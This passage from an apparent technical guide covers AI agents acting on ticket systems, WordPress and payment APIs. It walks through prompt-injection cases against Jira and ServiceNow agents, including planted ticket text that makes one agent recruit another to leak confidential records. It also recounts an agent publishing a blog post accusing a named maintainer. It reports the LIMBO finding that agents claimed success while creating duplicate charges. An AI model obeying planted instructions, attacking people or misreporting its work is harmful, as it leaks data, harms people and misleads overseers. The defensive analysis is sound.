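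Cato's researchers present the problem as a general pattern rather than a fault in Atlassian's product. This seems right, since any ticket system with a similar agent would have the same problem. But they report only that the attack worked, not how often, so we can't tell from the demonstration how likely it is to succeed against a given model. They suggest using a rule in Cato's own product that blocks or reports MCP calls that create, add or edit something. Blocking these calls would have kept the data out of the ticket, but it would also stop the agent from updating tickets at all, while reporting them alerts someone but lets the change go ahead.

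Atlassian appears not to have answered Cato publicly, and Infosecurity Magazine's article contains no comment from the company. In an undated note to customers that doesn't mention Cato, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action". The company acknowledges that models are highly susceptible to instructions hidden in the data they read. It advises customers to give agents minimal access, have a person approve any change and log what agents do. The advice is sensible but leaves most of the work to customers, although administrators can now turn on Atlassian controls that handle part of it.

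In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published a similar attack on Cursor, the code editor from the Supabase demonstration, connected to a Jira MCP server. Snyk (2025), which sells security tools for developers, attributes such attacks to the combination of untrusted input, an agent that can act, and access to sensitive data such as credentials. A developer's machine often has all three. Removing any one would stop the attack, but untrusted input is the hardest for a support desk to remove.

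### How one Now Assist agent enlisted another

AppOmni published research in November 2025 showing that limiting one agent's tools may not help if that agent can pass work to another. The researcher, Aaron Costello, used two agents that ServiceNow supplied with Now Assist. One categorised incidents and could only read them, while the other managed records and could read, create and update many kinds of ticket.

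Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, with the help of other agents if necessary. An administrator then asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent couldn't make the change, so ServiceNow's software passed the work to the record-management agent, which copied the confidential text. The low-level user then opened his own ticket and read the copied text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

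Both agents ran with the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the conversation, but the second agent had more powerful tools. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records.

The attack relied on a feature called agent discovery, which lets agents find each other and share a task. Three defaults enabled it:

| Default at the time | Effect | Safer choice |
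|---|---|---|
| Both language models on offer supported discovery | Any agent could ask for help | A model without discovery, if one is available |
| Agents published to the same channel joined one team | A reading agent and a writing agent could work together | Separate teams for separate tasks |
| A published agent was discoverable | The software could pick it for another agent's task | No discovery for agents with powerful tools |

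ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, then revised its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. Costello largely agrees about the mechanism. The Hacker News, a security news site, quotes him as saying that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain defaults. They disagree about whether customers should have to find and change those defaults. Costello notes that agents often end up on the same team without their users realising it, which makes ServiceNow's answer less convincing.

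The three defaults may not have been enough for the attack to succeed, though. AppOmni says such attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run autonomously, and advises customers to supervise every tool that changes records or sends email. In another AppOmni test, the record-management agent's tool for creating records was supervised, so an administrator may have to relax some settings before the attack can work unnoticed. One setting, `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`, makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if any one of them is. It is off by default and should stay off.

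Separate teams are probably the more dependable of these measures, because they don't require an employee to notice a suspicious request among many routine ones. On a team with no agent that could write, the categorising agent could still have read the planted instructions, but it couldn't have found another agent to carry them out.

### CVE-2025-12420: impersonating a ServiceNow user

The agent-discovery attack depends on a privileged user who has logged in. In October 2025, Costello reported a flaw to ServiceNow that let an outsider pose as such a user. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, an attacker could impersonate another user without logging in and do anything that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

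AppOmni traces the vulnerability to connections that ServiceNow had added so that outside agents could talk to its own. The connections used the same fixed secret at every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any company where they were active. They also identified the sender by email address, without a password or a second login step. An attacker who knew an administrator's address could therefore start a conversation as that administrator.

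Costello thought the risk from impersonation alone was fairly small. Replies went to an address that the attacker didn't control, so the worst he found was a misleading message to support staff. The flaw became critical because an attacker could also reach Now Assist agents the same way. In his test, an outsider used one of them, the record-management agent, to create a new administrator account and log in. The attack worked even with agents that the company hadn't made available in any chat, as long as they were active.

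The record-management agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the conversation where the attacker was posing as the administrator, so the attacker could approve the changes. Supervision and delegated permissions give no protection if the service misidentifies the user. ServiceNow limited the agent to its user's rights, but it had identified the attacker as the administrator.

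AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October. It also replaced the shared secret and removed the record-management agent. Customers who run their own installations had to apply the update themselves. The fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. When ServiceNow published its advisory in January, The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw.

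AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, though the claim also promotes the company's monitoring product. The flaw was an ordinary login failure and involved no prompt injection. Because companies can build their own similar connections, AppOmni advises them to require a second login step before linking an outside identity to an account, review new agents before use and switch off those that nobody needs. ServiceNow's administration tools flag agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

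### How well agents handle service-desk work

In these cases the agents followed instructions in an attacker's text or messages. Agents also make mistakes on legitimate requests, and researchers at ServiceNow have built several tests that measure how often agents complete such requests.

The most relevant benchmark for this kind of work is EnterpriseOps-Gym (2026), which simulates a company's software with 164 database tables and 512 tools. The researchers gave 14 models 1,150 tasks written by experts in eight areas of work, including IT support, customer service and human resources. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 37.4% of the tasks. When the researchers supplied a plan prepared by a person, scores rose by 14 to 35 percentage points. This suggests that the models often failed to work out which steps a task needed, a problem that better tool declarations alone won't solve.

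The 37.4% is not an estimate of how many ordinary tickets an agent would handle correctly, because the tasks are deliberately long and a help desk also receives many simple requests. The best score today is probably higher, since Anthropic has released several stronger models after Claude Opus 4.5. Scores also rose quickly on WorkArena, an earlier test from ServiceNow in which agents operate its platform through a web browser. In results from December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 39.1% of the tasks at the middle level of difficulty, while GPT-4o, released only months earlier, completed 8.5%.

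EnterpriseOps-Gym also included some tasks that were impossible to carry out, where the correct response was to decline. The best model declined only 53.9% of them. This result may matter more for live ticket systems than the previous one, because an agent that attempts an impossible request may change several records before it gets stuck, and in a real company each change could send emails or start an approval.

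## Publishing through a content management system

A content management system (CMS) stores a website's text and images and builds the pages that visitors see. Staff write in its editor, and programs can do the same work through its API. Anyone can read an error that an agent publishes on a public web page, whereas only a few colleagues and perhaps one customer can read a wrong comment on a ticket.

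### One field separates a draft from a public page

WordPress, an open-source CMS that runs more websites than any other, calls a blog entry a post. According to WordPress' *Posts*, part of its reference for developers, a program creates one by sending a POST request to `/wp/v2/posts`. The wholesaler's agent might send this:

```
POST /wp-json/wp/v2/posts HTTP/1.1
Host: www.example.com
Authorization: Basic ABC123
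Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "December opening hours",
 "content": "<p>We close at 4 pm on 24 December.</p>",
 "status": "draft"}
```

The credential is an application password, which WordPress issues to a program so that it doesn't need the user's own. The content is HTML, the language of web pages. The `status` field determines who can read the post:

| Status | Who can read the post |
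|---|---|
| `draft` | Logged-in users who may edit it |
| `pending` | The same users, while the post waits for review |
| `private` | Logged-in users with permission to read private posts |
| `future` | Everyone, from the date given in the request |
| `publish` | Everyone, immediately |

WordPress saves a new post as a draft if the request leaves out the status, as a WordPress tutorial demonstrates. To publish the post, the program sets the status to "publish", either in the original request or in a later one to the post's URL.

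To stop an agent from publishing, a gateway has to read the body of each request and know the page's current status. A rule that looks only for the word `publish` would miss the status `future`, which makes WordPress publish the post later without another request. It would also miss changes to a page that is already public, because those requests don't have to mention the status, and the new text goes live at once.

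Contentful, a commercial CMS, instead has a separate API address for publishing. When a program edits a published entry, the old version stays live until someone publishes the new one. A gateway can allow edits and block publication by checking only the address of each request, much as it can with Jira's transitions.

WordPress also restricts publication by role. WordPress' *Roles and Capabilities* lists what each role may do, and four of its permissions matter most for an agent:

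| Role | Write drafts | Publish its own posts | Edit other people's posts | Post unfiltered HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Author | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Editor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on Multisite |
| Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on Multisite |

If an agent with a contributor's account tries to set a post's status to `publish` or `future` (scheduled), WordPress rejects the request, whatever led the model to make it. The agent also can't edit its posts after someone else has published them.

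### What agents can do by default

Since version 6.9, WordPress has let developers register single operations, called abilities. Each ability has a schema for its input and a function that checks the user's permissions. The official MCP Adapter plugin offers these abilities to agents. WordPress' *From Abilities to AI Agents* (2026) explains that the adapter's default server has only three tools, which list the abilities, describe one and run one.

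The agent runs every ability through the same tool, `mcp-adapter-execute-ability`, so the `Mcp-Name` header doesn't show which ability it is using. Developers who want the header to show this can build a custom server with a separate tool for each ability.

The adapter alone doesn't let an agent publish. Abilities are private until a developer marks them as public, and the three that come with WordPress only return information about the site, the current user and the server. WordPress' *Merge Proposal* (2026) set out further abilities for reading posts, settings and users, which WordPress now offers in a separate AI plugin. The proposal postponed `core/manage-content`, an ability that could publish a post or move it to the trash, to version 7.2 or later.

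Marking an ability as public only makes it visible to agents. WordPress (2026) warns developers not to treat the mark as a security boundary, because the ability's own permission check must determine who may run it. The result of that check depends on the account the agent uses. *From Abilities to AI Agents* recommends a dedicated user with limited permissions, but its sample configurations connect the agent as an administrator.

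Other plugins add abilities that write, and their defaults differ. *Enable Abilities for MCP* turns on all its abilities when the site's owner first activates it, including those that create posts. *Agent Abilities for MCP* offers 153 abilities and leaves each one off until the owner enables it.

Automattic's hosting service WordPress.com runs its own MCP server, which was read-only until the company added write access on 20 March 2026. The server is available on paid plans, and customers have to turn it on. According to Webhosting.today's *WordPress.com gives AI agents write access to your site* (2026), the agent describes each action and waits for the user to agree, and the service saves new posts as drafts. Gilbane, a publication on content technology, adds that users get a warning when a change to a published page will go live immediately. The agent's description can be wrong, so a careful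 user should also read the draft.

If the harness has a tool that calls WordPress's ordinary API, none of these defaults apply, and only the account's role limits what the agent can do.

### Removing a page does not recall what it said

In a CMS, a draft is the nearest equivalent to an uncommitted database transaction. Once the draft is published, other machines begin to copy it.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent publishes a price list at 9:00 that includes one customer's confidential discount. An employee notices and moves the post to the trash at 9:20. But a content delivery network, which keeps copies of web pages on servers around the world, saved the page at 9:19. If it keeps copies for an hour, it may show the discount until 10:19. Some subscribers' software has also downloaded and stored the text from the site's feed, a machine-readable list of new posts.

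| Copy | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| The page itself | Restore an earlier version or move it to the trash |
| Content delivery network | Clear the copy or wait for it to expire |
| Feed reader | Publish a correction, which may not replace the stored text |
| Email to subscribers | Send a second email |
| Search engine or web archive | Ask the operator to remove it |
| Reader's screenshot | Usually nothing |

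New routes like these keep appearing. In October 2026, for example, WordPress released an experimental feature that offers a site's posts in Markdown, a plain-text format, so that AI systems can read them more easily.

Rolling back the page itself is usually simple. WordPress keeps earlier versions of a post, and a program can read an old version through the API and write it back with an ordinary update. Deleted posts stay in the trash for 30 days. But a delete request with `force` set to true bypasses the trash, and on WordPress.com, deleting a category or tag is permanent. An agent that tidies up a site's categories can therefore do damage that is harder to reverse than deleting a post.

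Whether a rollback is enough depends on the page's content. Restoring the correct opening hours repairs most of the harm from publishing wrong ones. If the page contained a password, the company has to change it, because someone may have copied it. A false statement about a person needs a public correction, since readers who saw the original may never return to the page.

The news site Ars Technica withdrew an article in February 2026 because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer the article misquoted, linked to an archived copy in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, so his readers could still see the invented quotations after the site removed them.

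### When generated HTML contains a script

HTML can include scripts, which are programs that run in the browser of anyone who opens the page. A model might include one because the user asked for a map or a booking form, or because the agent copied material from a source where someone had hidden a script. Security researchers call the second case stored cross-site scripting because the CMS stores the script and delivers it to every visitor.

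A browser runs such a script as if it were the site's own code. The script might record what a reader types into a form. It can do more if a logged-in administrator opens the page, because the browser attaches the administrator's session to requests the script sends to WordPress. The script could, for example, create a new administrator account for an attacker.

To prevent this, the server sanitises the HTML before storing it. WordPress keeps only the tags and attributes on a permitted list, which allows paragraphs, links and images but excludes script tags and attributes that run code. The server is the right place for this filter because every request passes through it, including those from clients that skip the harness's checks.

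WordPress doesn't apply the filter to users who have the `unfiltered_html` permission. As of 2026, WordPress lists both editors and administrators as having it on an ordinary site. A script that would be removed from a generated post submitted through a contributor's account may therefore still work if the agent uses an editor's account. Even if the post is only a draft, the script can run when an administrator previews it. A site's owner can withdraw the permission from everyone with the `DISALLOW_UNFILTERED_HTML` setting, but staff then can't add their own scripts.

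The filter doesn't evaluate meaning, so it allows links to fraudulent websites. WordPress's own code has also had security flaws. Version 6.9.2, released on 10 March 2026, fixed ten vulnerabilities, and WordPress's *What's new for developers March 2026* (2026) lists stored cross-site scripting in navigation menus among them.

### The AI Engine flaws of 2025

AI Engine, a plugin with more than 100,000 active installations, adds chatbots and an MCP server to WordPress. In 2025, Wordfence, which sells WordPress security software, disclosed two serious flaws in the plugin. Both gave attackers direct access to the MCP server, without needing to mislead a model.

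Wordfence found the first flaw in May. *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) describes how the plugin failed to check properly who was calling its MCP functions. Anyone with a subscriber account, the lowest role in WordPress, could use all of them, and many sites let visitors register as subscribers. The developer corrected the check in version 2.8.4.

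The researcher Emiliano Versini reported the second flaw, CVE-2025-11749, in October. AI Engine had a "No-Auth URL" option that put the token in the web address for clients that couldn't send it in a header. WordPress publishes an index of its API addresses, which included this one, so a stranger could read the token and connect to the MCP server. According to Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025), the attacker could then call `wp_update_user` to become an administrator.

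Wordfence rated this flaw 9.8 out of 10. It affected every version up to 3.1.3, and version 3.1.4 fixed it. A site that had used the option also needed a new token, because an attacker might already have the old one.

eSecurity Planet's *AI Engine Flaw Exposes 100,000 WordPress Sites to Attack* overstates the danger in its title. The figure counts installations, but the option was off by default, and only sites that had turned it on exposed a token. Nobody seems to have published how many did.

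An agent that writes posts does not need a function that changes users' roles. If AI Engine's server had run with an author's permissions, an attacker who stole the token could have published and deleted posts but not taken over the site. Saving posts as drafts for review would not have helped, because an attacker with administrator access can publish without a reviewer.

### An agent's post about a software maintainer

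The best-documented case of an agent publishing something its user may not have authorised also involves Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the library, and Shambaugh rejected it. According to Willison (2026), the account replied with a link to a blog entry it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping.

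The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator described a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and had its own accounts. The operator left it running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why.

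That stated aim did not include attacking a maintainer, but the operator's word is the only evidence of the agent's instructions. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" agent and notes that people had posed as agents on moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The case therefore shows that someone connected an apparently autonomous agent to a public blog and that it published accusations against a named person, but a person may have suggested those accusations.

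The operator had at least given the agent a way to publish. Its blog was on GitHub Pages, which turns the files in a repository into a website, so the agent could publish by adding a file. Nobody had to approve the entry first unless the operator had set up a review step.

### Draft-first publishing

A company can let an agent write drafts and leave publication to a person or a separate account. In WordPress this takes three steps:

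1. An administrator gives the agent a contributor's account.
2. The agent saves its post with the status `pending`.
3. An editor reads the post and publishes it, or sends it back.

The agent's role has to prevent it from publishing, because planted text could override an instruction to save only drafts. Readers' comments are a likely source of such text. WordPress's proposal for new abilities puts protection against prompt injection "out of scope" and leaves it to the agents that read the stored text.

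A contributor's account can't upload images. It also can't edit published pages, so the agent has to propose each correction as a new draft for an editor to copy into the published page. The account can keep editing a pending post, so an agent might change the text after the editor has read it. The harness should prevent this, or the editor should check the latest version before publishing.

The main drawback of having an editor review each post is delay. If an agent writes 20 posts a day and an editor spends six minutes on each, the reviews take two hours a day. A post that the agent finishes on Friday evening may wait until Monday, which is acceptable for a product guide but not for a notice that the website is down. A program with its own account could publish such notices, provided it follows fixed rules, such as filling in a template that staff have approved. A second language model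 would be less safe here, because instructions hidden in the draft could mislead it too.

Critics object that reviewers approve drafts without reading them. An editor who spends ten seconds on each of those 20 posts will miss a wrong price in the fifth paragraph. There seems to be little direct evidence on how carefully editors read agents' drafts, but the risk probably grows with the number of drafts. Asking for approval of every action, as WordPress.com does, could increase that risk.

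Even hasty approval has some value, because the agent can't publish overnight or put out hundreds of posts before anyone notices. Some errors are also obvious at a glance. The entry about Shambaugh had his name in its web address, and an operator who had to click "Publish" could have asked why. For prices, legal notices and statements about people, the company needs an editor with time to read the whole text, and it can make that time by having the agent write fewer posts.

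## What happens when a request times out or only half succeeds

Sometimes a service sends no response to a request, not even an error. The executor waits for a fixed time, say 30 seconds, and then reports a timeout to the model. The agent must then decide whether to send the request again, and either choice can be wrong.

### A lost request looks the same as a lost reply

Suppose the wholesaler's agent charges a customer €80 for an order through a payment service, and the request times out. There are three main possibilities:

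| What happened | Charges so far | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The request got lost on the way | None, and none will follow | Send it again |
| The service charged the customer, but its reply got lost | One | Nothing |
| The request is still waiting in a queue | None, but one will follow | Wait |

The executor receives nothing in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart. A longer timeout makes the third case rarer but doesn't help with the other two.

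Leach explains in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article for the payment company Stripe, that a client that never connected can safely try again. But if the connection breaks while the service is working or replying, the client doesn't know whether a retry is safe. An error code doesn't always settle this, because a service can make a change and then return code 500, a general server error. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns customers that retries in this situation can repeat changes or create more resources than they intended.

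A program can easily perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until the service confirms it. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* contrasts these with performing an action exactly once, which is harder. A developer who can't guarantee exactly one execution has to decide whether a missed action or a repeated one is worse. In AWS's sample code for long-running programs, a step that updates a user's record may run several times, but a step that charges a card runs at most once, with retries switched off. The company may then fail to collect a payment, but it won't collect the same one twice.

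### Why checking first does not always prevent a duplicate

A careful agent makes a read-back, a query after a write to learn whether it took effect. If the payment service charged the customer and only the reply got lost, the read-back shows the charge, and the agent moves on. But it fails if the request is still on its way:

| Time | Event | Charges on record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The executor sends the charge, which gets stuck in a queue | 0 |
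| 30 s | The executor gives up waiting | 0 |
| 31 s | The agent lists the customer's charges and finds none | 0 |
| 32 s | The agent sends the charge again, and the service carries it out | 1 |
| 90 s | The first request leaves the queue, and the service carries it out too | 2 |

The customer has now paid €160. The read-back at 31 seconds was accurate, and another at 89 seconds would have shown only the retry's charge. By 90 seconds, the agent may well have told the user that everything went through.

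Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no policy based only on checking can rule this out. Li compares a situation where the first request is lost for good with one where it is stuck and will take effect later. Until the stuck request takes effect, every read-back gives the same result in both situations.

Any agent that is certain to complete the charge in the first situation has to resend the request at some point, at most T seconds after the timeout. If the stuck request in the second situation takes longer than T seconds to arrive, the agent sees the same evidence in both situations, so it resends there too. The original then arrives and creates a duplicate. Waiting longer before resending increases T, but a long enough delay still leads to a duplicate. A more capable model can't avoid this by reasoning, because the evidence that would distinguish the two situations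 doesn't exist yet.

The agent can avoid this problem by accepting that it may not complete the task, for example by stopping to ask a person. If the delay has a known limit, the agent can also rely on checking whether the request took effect. Suppose the payment service guarantees that a request takes effect within 120 seconds of being sent or not at all, and that new charges appear in its list within another 60 seconds. The agent can check after 180 seconds and, if it finds no charge, safely send the request again. Li notes that few APIs document such a limit.

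### How idempotency keys work

Under the HTTP standard, PUT and DELETE are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect, while POST and PATCH are not. A charge normally uses POST, as do a new ticket, a comment and a blog post. An idempotency key makes such a write safe to repeat. It is an identifier that the client sends with the write so that the service carries it out at most once, however often the client repeats it:

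```
POST /charges HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ABC123
Content-Type: application/json
Idempotency-Key: "8e03978e-40d5-43e8-bc93-6894a57f9324"

{"customer": "customer-07", "amount": 8000, "currency": "eur"}
```

In the timeline above, the agent would send the same key at 0 and at 32 seconds. The retry arrives first, so the service charges the customer and stores the key with the result. When the original arrives at 90 seconds, the service finds the key and returns the stored result without charging again. If the original had arrived first, the service would have treated the retry as the repeat. The agent can therefore keep sending the charge with the same key until it gets an answer, without needing to know what happened to the first request.

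Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard form for these keys. Their document was still an IETF draft in late October. It recommends these responses:

| What the service receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A new key | Processes the request |
| A key from a completed request | Reports the completed result |
| A key from a request still in progress | Returns code 409, and the client can try again later |
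| A used key with different content | Returns code 422 |
| No key, although the operation requires one | Returns code 400 |

Many payment companies support idempotency keys, but they accept them in different places. Stripe uses the header `Idempotency-Key`, PayPal uses `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square expects a field in the request body. A client can't assume that adding a key works, because a service that doesn't support the header may ignore it. MCP's `idempotentHint` is only a hint to the client that repeating a call is harmless, so it can't replace a key.

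Some services also delete idempotency keys after a while. Chargebee, which sells billing software, recognises a repeated key for 30 minutes. Stripe may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old (*Idempotent requests*), and Amazon Pay keeps them indefinitely. If an agent's charge times out on Friday and the agent repeats it on Monday, Chargebee would treat the repeat as a new charge. Before repeating it, the agent should check whether the first charge went through, and the harness should check that any approval still holds, since someone may have withdrawn it in the meantime. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger of withdrawn approval.

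Stripe stores the responses to failed requests as well as successful ones. If the first attempt returned a 500 error after the operation had begun, every retry with the same idempotency key returns the same error. A model might generate a new key to get past the error, but Stripe would then treat the request as a new charge. Before using a new key, the agent should check whether the failed attempt changed anything.

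Keys make retries safe for the customer, but too many retries can still overload a struggling service. Leach recommends that a client double its wait after each failure and add a random amount to each wait, so that thousands of clients don't all retry at the same moment.

Some writes are harmless to repeat without a key, such as setting a product's price to €10.50. But if a request is delayed and someone changes the price to €9.80 in the meantime, the old request may overwrite that change when it arrives. The agent can prevent this with a conditional write, which asks the service to set the price to €10.50 only if it is still €10. The service then rejects the late request because the price is no longer €10.

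### Who should choose the key

A key protects a write only if every attempt uses the same one, and two separate writes must have different keys. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate the key from the request:

key = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

The hash function turns its input into a short string and always gives the same string for the same input. The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the period in which the request falls, such as a particular minute or hour. A harness that restarts after a crash can recalculate the key, so it doesn't have to store it. However, the time bucket causes two problems.

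The first is that a retry may fall into the next bucket. With one-minute buckets, a request sent at 12:00:50 belongs to the bucket for 12:00, and a retry at 12:01:22 belongs to the one for 12:01. The retry gets a new key, and the service charges the customer again. If the first request can fall anywhere in a bucket of length B, the probability that a retry g seconds later gets a different key is

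P = min(1, g/B).

For a retry after 32 seconds, this is about 53% with one-minute buckets and 0.9% with one-hour buckets.

Longer buckets make the second problem worse, so no bucket length solves both problems. Two identical actions in the same bucket get the same key even if the user wants both. Suppose a customer buys an €80 gift voucher at 12:05 and another at 12:20. With one-hour buckets, the second charge has the same key as the first, so the payment service returns the first result without taking any money. The agent receives a success response and sends the second voucher for free.

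Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm passes the same key to every attempt within one tool call, so the first problem arises only if something recalculates the key. A harness might do this if it restarts or treats the model's next tool call as a new action, both of which can easily happen after a timeout.

The payload can change between attempts too. AWS's software for making functions idempotent treats two payloads with the same data as different by default if their spacing differs. A model can also reword a comment from "The fix is live." to "The fix is now live.", which would produce a new key even within the same bucket.

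Amazon prefers to let the caller supply the identifier. In a Builders' Library passage quoted on the web annotation site Hypothesis, the company notes that a customer who sends two identical requests for a server may want two servers. Jena and colleagues likewise recommend a random key. The harness can generate this key when it accepts a new action, save it before the first attempt, and use it for every retry.

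The harness still has to work out whether a second tool call is a retry or a new action. This is easier if the action already has an identifier. In an AWS example, the service can refuse a second refund with the same payment reference. The wholesaler could similarly derive each key from the order number, so that vouchers in different orders get different keys and a retry keeps the same key even if it is reworded or delayed.

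### The LIMBO study of nine models

Li built LIMBO, a test environment with six simulated services for billing, tickets, email, social media posts, databases and software deployment. Agents carried out ordinary tasks, such as announcing a release on two platforms and emailing a summary, while LIMBO injected faults into particular requests. A ledger recorded every effect, so a program could count duplicates without relying on the agent's report. The September 2026 study covers 25,930 runs with nine models. Li tested all nine in a minimal harness and some of them also in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

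The results below are for the minimal harness. They cover six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two weaker ones. Li left a ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because it completed only part of the test.

| Fault | What the agent sees | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gets lost | A timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
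| The service makes the change but returns an error | Code 500 | 8% | 47% |
| The request is still in flight | A timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivers the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

When a reply was lost, frontier models nearly always handled it correctly by checking whether the write had gone through before retrying. That check often failed when the original request had not yet finished. Astra did best in this case, creating duplicates in 25% of episodes, while Grok 4.7 created them in 72%. When the network delivered a request twice, all six models had almost the same duplicate rate, because the agent saw only a success and had no sign of a problem. In the 26% of episodes without duplicates, the write presumably already accepted an idempotency key or was harmless to repeat.

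These percentages cover only episodes in which the fault occurred, so they don't show how often real requests fail in these ways. In episodes without a fault, the agents created no duplicates. The services were simulated, although Li modelled their rules on real ones. Every task also told the agent to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back can resolve, mostly among the weaker models. A user who asks the agent to bill a customer without adding that instruction may therefore see more duplicates than the table suggests.

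#### Keys worked better than waiting

In the original setup, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted keys. Li repeated part of the study with four models and let every non-idempotent write accept a key. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. Agents retried in-flight requests with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries created a duplicate.

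Li also tested a harness that waited before checking. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds completed 99% of the tasks without a duplicate, compared with 91% for agents with keys, so waiting works well if the delay is short and known. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour completed only 84% of the tasks without a duplicate, and an episode took 50 simulated minutes on average. Agents with keys reached 92% in less than one minute.

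All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating an in-flight request created a duplicate. Almost all were using a service whose lists took time to show new writes, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error message. But the lag begins only when the request takes effect, and the agents couldn't know when that would be.

Giving an agent an unreliable way to check whether a write succeeded can be worse than giving it none. Frontier models duplicated about 30% of the non-idempotent writes they could check, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened and always told the truth. Asking would work less well in a company where the operator has to search the same slow list as the agent.

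#### Automatic retries and false reports of success

The choice of harness made little difference, with duplicate rates between 26% and 30% in all four. Software that repeated requests without telling the model did make a difference. When Li added automatic retries of the kind many client libraries perform after timeouts and server errors, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. If the reply to a write was lost, the software repeated the write before the model could check whether the first attempt had succeeded. Stripe's Ruby library also retries automatically, but it sends the same key each time, so the customer pays once. A harness developer should find out whether a library's retries reuse the same key before giving the library to an agent.

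Having software check on the model's behalf can also increase duplicates. Li tested a layer that did the read-back itself and told the model so. With this layer, GPT-6 Sol asked a human less often and relied on the check, which couldn't detect requests still being processed. Its duplicate rate in those cases rose from 50% to 71%.

In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, although the final report had a place for that. The user would have had no reason to look for a second charge. A company that wants to find duplicates has to search the service's records, for instance for two charges with the same order number.

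In a smaller simulation with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, Mansoor and colleagues also found that checking reduces duplicates. At the highest fault level, software that checked before each retry cut duplicates from 72% to 20% in a task that sent a welcome message. The comparison favors the software because the researchers had told the other agent to retry without checking. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried created duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for one that checked and then retried if necessary. The agent that never retried also completed slightly more tasks, so it is sometimes better not to retry a write when its outcome is uncertain.

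### Partial batches and rollback in one database

A single request can contain many changes, and the service may carry out only some of them. Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends a batch that raises 100 prices by 5%. The service updates one product at a time but stops after 60, and the request times out. If the agent repeats the whole batch, the last 40 prices rise by 5% as intended, but the first 60 rise twice, for a total increase of 10.25% (1.05² − 1).

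If a batch of 5% price increases may have only partly succeeded, the agent should read the prices back and send only the missing changes. This requires a record of the old prices, because a product that now costs €10.50 may have cost that much before the update. It is safer for the batch to state each new price, since setting a price to €10.50 twice does no harm. But the agent has to resend the original list of new prices. If it recalculates them by adding 5% to the current prices, it will raise some prices twice.

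Mansoor and colleagues point out that an API may also return a success code (200) after applying only some of the changes in a batch. Their software therefore checks an invoice's number and amount as well as whether the invoice exists. In LIMBO, the four models created duplicates after 25% of partial batches. The rate fell to zero when the service accepted a key for the whole batch and resumed interrupted batches where they had stopped.

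If all 100 changes are in one database, the executor can avoid partial batches by putting them in one transaction. Leach notes that after a successful rollback, the client can safely repeat the whole operation.

The connection can still break just as the database commits, in which case the executor doesn't know whether the changes took effect. It can resolve this by storing an idempotency key in the same transaction:

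```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO completed_actions (key)
  VALUES ('8e03978e-40d5-43e8-bc93-6894a57f9324');
UPDATE products SET price = price * 1.05
  WHERE category = 'paper';
COMMIT;
```

The `completed_actions` table allows each key only once. If the first attempt committed, the retry fails at the `INSERT`, and the database rolls it back before any price changes. If the first attempt failed, the rollback removed its key, so the retry can go ahead. If the first attempt is still running, PostgreSQL makes the retry wait for it to finish. This works because the key and the prices are in the same database and always change together. A payment service can apply the same method to its own records, but the wholesaler can't include another company's service in its transaction.

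### Compensating actions across several services

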